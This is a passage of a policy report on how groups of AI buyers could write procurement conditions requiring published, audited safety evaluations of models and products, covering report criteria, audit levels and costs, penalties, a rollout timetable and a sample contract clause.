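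Most private buyers and funders are not bound by these rules. A bank or a charity can ask for results on every model a developer has made, and the developer can agree or lose the sale. Competition law could be a problem if rival banks agreed to boycott any developer that refused, so they would need legal advice before making this kind of joint commitment, which gives buyers the most leverage.

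## How should a condition be designed so that it spreads?

A group of buyers that wants safety evaluation to become normal has to decide which models to cover, what a report must contain, who reads and checks it, and what happens to a vendor that doesn't comply. These choices affect one another. For example, if developers publish their results, a ten-person company that could never have obtained them by asking can use them too.

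### Which models and products should it cover?

A buyer could copy the revenue threshold in state law and cover only models from developers that earn over $500 million a year. Those developers can afford the tests, and the threshold is easy to apply. But nobody would have to test the finished product, which is also the main gap in the laws. A buyer could instead cover products by their use, such as anything that advises patients. That would include the clinic's assistant but miss an office chatbot whose underlying model could help someone write malware. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists matching the burden to the risk among the difficulties that cybersecurity procurement rules have faced.

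Dividing the work avoids most of this problem. The developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, and the vendor tests the product on the buyer's kind of task. Both should test the version that the buyer will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a developer's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as a version adapted for a single customer. A condition that covers only the model being bought is also easier for a public buyer to defend legally than one that covers every model the developer has made.

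Buyers also have to decide where to put the condition. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, city employees buy cheap AI tools with government purchasing cards, accept donated ones and use free ones. Vendors also add AI features to contracts that cities already have. A condition that appears only in tender documents doesn't cover any of these tools or features. A city could also apply it to contract renewals and to the list of software its staff may use.

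### What should a report contain?

If a buyer asks only for "safety test results", it will probably get answers as thin as those on many of the FactSheets. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a far more exact list after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, which put a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

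| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat | who might misuse the ability, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks it |
| Test and marking | the number and format of the questions, and who or what marked the answers |
| Drawing out abilities | the exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the testers' methods |
| Performance | average scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
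| Comparison | how human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | the conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for a complete answer. To meet the minimum on thresholds, it must state whether a score is strong evidence about the dangerous ability. A complete answer gives the score ranges and states whether the developer chose them before or after the test. In the standard's sample answer, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would require more tests.

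McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with empty phrases. For instance, they ask whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test. Many answers need only a few sentences, and a three-page template helps developers write them. A developer can also leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

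*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 can apply to one test. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly. Buyers could reasonably require those 16 straight away, since a leading developer has already done each of them to some extent. Individual tests met far fewer criteria, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 that applied to it.

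None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They all lacked an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what would have disproved the conclusion. The reports predate the standard, so newer ones may be better.

Reed and colleagues show how much such details can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A buyer who saw only the first result could have concluded that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

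A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a developer could get full marks for carefully describing a weak test or one that the model failed badly. Buyers should therefore use the standard to decide whether a report is complete, and then read the results. Buyers would also need versions of the standard for cyberattacks and other dangers. McCaslin and colleagues expect those to be fairly easy to write, though methods such as red-teaming raise further questions.

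IEEE 3119, the engineering association IEEE's standard for buying AI, can help buyers with their side of the work. IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes: defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Evaluating the vendor and the product separately is useful because a management certificate covers only the vendor. During monitoring, the buyer can ask for new results after an update.

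But the standard took nearly four years to write. IEEE approved the project in September 2021, according to IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, and published the standard in May 2025. It has 177 pages and costs $172 from one reseller, so few small towns will work through it. Buyers would do better to start with a short, free template and revise it every few months. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* proposes a website, modelled on a Brazilian one, to guide federal officials through an AI purchase. A site like that would be a good place to keep the template.

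### Who should see the results?

Buyers can get more detail if results are confidential, but published results reach more buyers and developers. The case for publishing is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, because most products are built on a few developers' models. The developer would publish the report and give hazardous details only to an auditor. When a vendor tests its own product, buyers could start by sharing the results within their group, since a candid list of failures is more useful to a clinic than public praise. Vendors held back on the FactSheets partly because they expected competitors to read them.

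Publishing results gives developers a reason to choose easy tests, so someone outside the company has to check how it ran them.

### Who should check, and what does it cost?

An attestation reveals little, and buyers can test only for common errors themselves. For dangerous abilities they need an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers:

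| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weeks to a few months; use of the model with safety filters on and off | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | abilities that take more skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | months; internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | carelessness; cherry-picked results | undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
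| 3 | several years; all models, data and decisions | most concealment | extremely sophisticated deception | several million dollars a year |
| 4 | continuous; several independent teams and surprise inspections | deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year and levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

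Even so, the estimates are useful because the invented $0.9 million evaluation in the earlier example falls between levels 1 and 2. At Anthropic's recent operating margin of 11%, a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it protected about $9 million of yearly sales, a tiny share of the company's revenue. But a level 1 audit would cost the invented vendor with $2 million in revenue between half and all of its yearly profit. Developers should therefore pay for audits of their models, and small vendors should need only cheaper tests of their products.

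A buyers' group could reasonably start with level 1. Level 2 would be much more valuable, because auditors repeat some of the developer's own evaluations and confirm that customers get the same model the auditors examined. But if the group required level 2 before enough auditors could do it, developers would face a queue like the one for Orange Book ratings.

An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Buyers could pay them instead. Level 1 audits of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index would cost about $4 million to $8 million in total, or $400,000 to $800,000 each if ten large buyers split the cost. A federal department or a big bank could afford that, and the buyers could then choose the auditors.

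Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This can happen when a company changes a filter or connects the model to other software, even if the model stays the same. A buyer could accept last year's review of how a company makes decisions but ask for new test results with each new model.

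### Floor or discriminator?

A discriminator, which gives extra points to bids with a report, is easier to start with than a requirement because no essential purchase fails when only two vendors have reports. But it is a weaker incentive. If the extra points change the winner in one bid out of three, Anthropic would need about $27 million of sales subject to the condition, rather than $9 million, to justify the $1 million audit. That difference hardly matters to a developer of Anthropic's size, so buyers could begin with points and still expect reports from the largest developers.

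Points work less well on developers that expect bad results, because they can skip the test and compete on price. The group should therefore announce at the start when the scored criterion will become a minimum requirement. European buyers can award points only for claims they can check, so they would need an audit or their own test from the first day.

### What can a small vendor reuse?

A small vendor should be able to rely on its developer's report for anything it hasn't changed. The harder cases are those in which it has changed something:

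| What the vendor has done | What it can reuse | What it has to test |
|---|---|---|
| used the developer's model and safeguards unchanged | the whole report | the product's answers on the buyer's tasks |
| connected the model to files, email or other software | results on what the model knows | what the product can do through those connections |
| switched off or replaced safeguards | results for the model without safeguards, if the report has them | its own safeguards |
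| retrained the model | the description of the tests | the dangerous abilities and refusals that retraining could affect |

The flow-down should require the developer to tell its vendors when it changes the model. For everything else, the vendor could give the buyer a link to the published report, so it wouldn't need to negotiate.

If the publisher of a downloadable model ignores the condition, vendors that use the model could split the cost of an audit. For a $450,000 audit, fifty vendors would pay $9,000 each. Buyers could also pay for one audit and publish it, which would stop the condition from driving small vendors towards the three largest developers.

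### What should follow a missing or false report?

The penalty should depend on what went wrong. If a report is a minimum requirement, a vendor without one can't win the contract and needs no further penalty. If an update makes the results out of date, the buyer could hold back part of each payment until it receives new ones. If the report contains an honest mistake, the developer should publish a correction as prominently as the original.

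Holding back part of the payment is too small a penalty to deter deliberate fraud. In the earlier example, buyers who provided 30% of a $20 million vendor's revenue required a real evaluation, and faking it saved the vendor $0.88 million. If those buyers held back 10% of their payments, the vendor would lose only $0.6 million, so faking would be profitable even if detection were certain. If they also stopped buying for a year, the vendor would lose $2.4 million in total, and faking would lose money on average once the chance of detection exceeded about 37%. A false report should therefore end the contract, and the buyer should tell the rest of the group.

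Buyers rarely ban suppliers for breaking a condition. A 1965 presidential order made US federal contractors take active steps to hire fairly, and *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) describes how the government enforced it. In 2004 officials reviewed about 1% of the workplaces it covered. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from federal work, out of an estimated 500,000 or more that had been contractors since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a fair-hiring plan or hand over data, and some 60% were later allowed back, typically after nine and a half months. A few random checks each year, with a moderate penalty that officials are willing to use, would probably get more suppliers to comply than a ban they almost never impose.

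### In what order should buyers introduce it?

The threshold model suggests that several buyers should commit together. They should also be different kinds of organisation, so that one election can't lead all of them to withdraw. The founding group could include, for example, a state government, a hospital group, a bank and a cloud marketplace.

A possible timetable is:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
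| March 2027 | The group announces the condition, publishes one template and records what developers already disclose. |
| July 2027 | Audited reports earn extra points. |
| January 2028 | Reports become a floor for products that run on large developers' models. |
| January 2029 | The floor extends to all other models, with shared audits for those that smaller vendors use. |

Large developers come first because they have the money, the staff and most of the customers. Starting with them also limits the first round to a dozen or so audits, which gives auditors time to train more people. The later date gives smaller developers an extra year to learn from the published reports. Without a fixed date, many of them would wait to see whether the group was serious.

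### What survives when the condition goes?

Miller provides the most encouraging evidence that a condition's effects can last after it stops applying. The 1965 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required firms with at least 50 employees and a federal contract of $50,000 or more to write yearly plans for hiring more minority workers where they employed too few. Miller used records from 1978 to 2004 to track workplaces before, during and after their companies were federal contractors. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its workforce, initially about 13.5%, rose by about 0.8 percentage points relative to workplaces that never had federal contracts. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after its company stopped being a contractor.

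Miller argues that the companies kept going because the rule had led them to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as trained personnel specialists, job tests and links with schools. Having paid for these, they had reason to keep using them. Hope of another contract seems a less likely explanation, because former contractors were about as likely to win one as companies that had never had one, and the effect was just as strong in former contractors that never won another. Miller couldn't rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their beliefs about Black applicants.

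Courts supervised hiring at some police forces after discrimination lawsuits. In a related study, *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) found that these forces kept their gains for fifteen years after the supervision ended, though Miller notes that the share of Black officers stopped growing.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) used a similar method on data from 2000 to 2014 and found that becoming a contractor had no effect on hiring. Randomly chosen audits also made no difference, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak enforcement. In addition, the companies Miller studied stopped being subject to a rule that still applied to others, so the practice remained common around them. When a government withdraws a rule from everyone at once, fewer companies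 may continue the practice.

That happened with software security in January 2026. Since 2022 the White House had required agencies to have software vendors attest that they followed certain secure development practices. Vought (2026) withdrew the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memo of less than two pages that called it "unproven and burdensome" and criticised it for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the attestation form.

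Lipner, the Orange Book veteran who now runs the industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. Lipner thinks that a company with a mature security programme could sign easily, that one form served the whole government, and that separate forms for each agency would take time away from making software safer. This supports a common template, but it also suggests that the attestation changed little at companies that already had good practices. It is too early to tell whether other companies have dropped the practices they attested to.

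The requirement was also easy to remove because it was imposed through memos. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already cancelled a plan to add collection of the forms to the main federal purchasing regulation. A regulation takes longer to adopt than a memo, but withdrawing it usually requires another round of public comment.

A condition is more likely to have a lasting effect if it makes vendors build something they will want to keep, such as a test, than if it asks for an attestation, which produces only a form. Suppose $0.7 million of the $0.9 million evaluation is spent on building the test and $0.2 million a year on running it. The $20 million vendor needed buyers who account for 15% of its revenue to insist before it would start. Once the test exists, buyers who account for about 3% are enough to keep it running. If a federal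 agency drops the condition but a few hospitals and banks keep it, the vendor will probably keep testing.

### A sample condition

A lawyer would have to adapt this draft to local law.

> **Safety evaluation of AI products**
>
> 1. We buy or renew an AI product only if the developer of the model inside it has published a report on that model. The report follows the attached template and gives the methods and results of tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons.
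> 2. The report covers the version we will use. A vendor that changes the model or its safeguards repeats the tests that the change could affect.
> 3. An auditor on the buyers' group's list has checked the report. The developer may give dangerous details to the auditor alone.
> 4. The vendor tests the finished product on tasks like ours and gives us the results, including the failures.
> 5. We may repeat any test and share what we find with the group.
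> 6. If a change makes a result out of date, the vendor tells us within 7 days and sends a new result within 30. If the new result is late, we hold back 10% of each payment until it arrives.
> 7. If a vendor knowingly gives us a false result, we end the contract and tell the group. If the developer's report was false and the vendor didn't know, the vendor has 90 days to switch to another model.
> 8. Clauses 1 to 3 apply from January 2028 to models from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and from January 2029 to all others. We publish every exception and the reason for it.

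Clause 8 may matter most. Agencies undermined the Orange Book by making exceptions that were each easy to defend, and a public list of exceptions would let vendors and other buyers see whether the group was doing the same.

### What should buyers measure after two years?

The number of reports alone would be a poor measure, since data availability statements multiplied while most researchers still kept their data to themselves. The group should record these measures before it announces the condition and again in March 2029:

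| Measure | The practice spread | It produced only documents |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that sell nothing to the group | more of them publish results | only the group's suppliers do |
| The seven criteria that no report met in 2025 | many reports now meet several | reports are longer but still omit them |
| Repeated tests | outsiders get similar results | developers' own results are usually better |
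| Failures | reports describe some, and developers fix them | nearly every result is favourable |
| Version tested | the one customers are using | one that the developer has replaced |
| Purchases | buyers can name some that a report changed | nobody can name one |
| Exceptions | few, and falling | common for popular products |
| Small vendors | they still bid | they have left, or sign whatever the buyer asks |

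Repeated tests are the most informative of these measures and the most expensive, but the group doesn't need many to rule out widespread cheating. If auditors repeat 30 randomly chosen tests and all the results match, the group can be 95% confident that fewer than one published result in ten is wrong. For the simpler measures, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system for continuously monitoring what developers publish about their evaluations, which could save the group from reading every report by hand.

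The group also has to separate its own influence from that of the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Developers would probably have published more by 2029 even without a buyers' group. The group should therefore look at developers too small for the state laws to require risk reports from them. Among these, it should compare developers whose customers or competitors face the condition with the rest. Some that publish may only be preparing for the 2029 deadline, so the group should check again a year or two later, especially if one of its founders has left.
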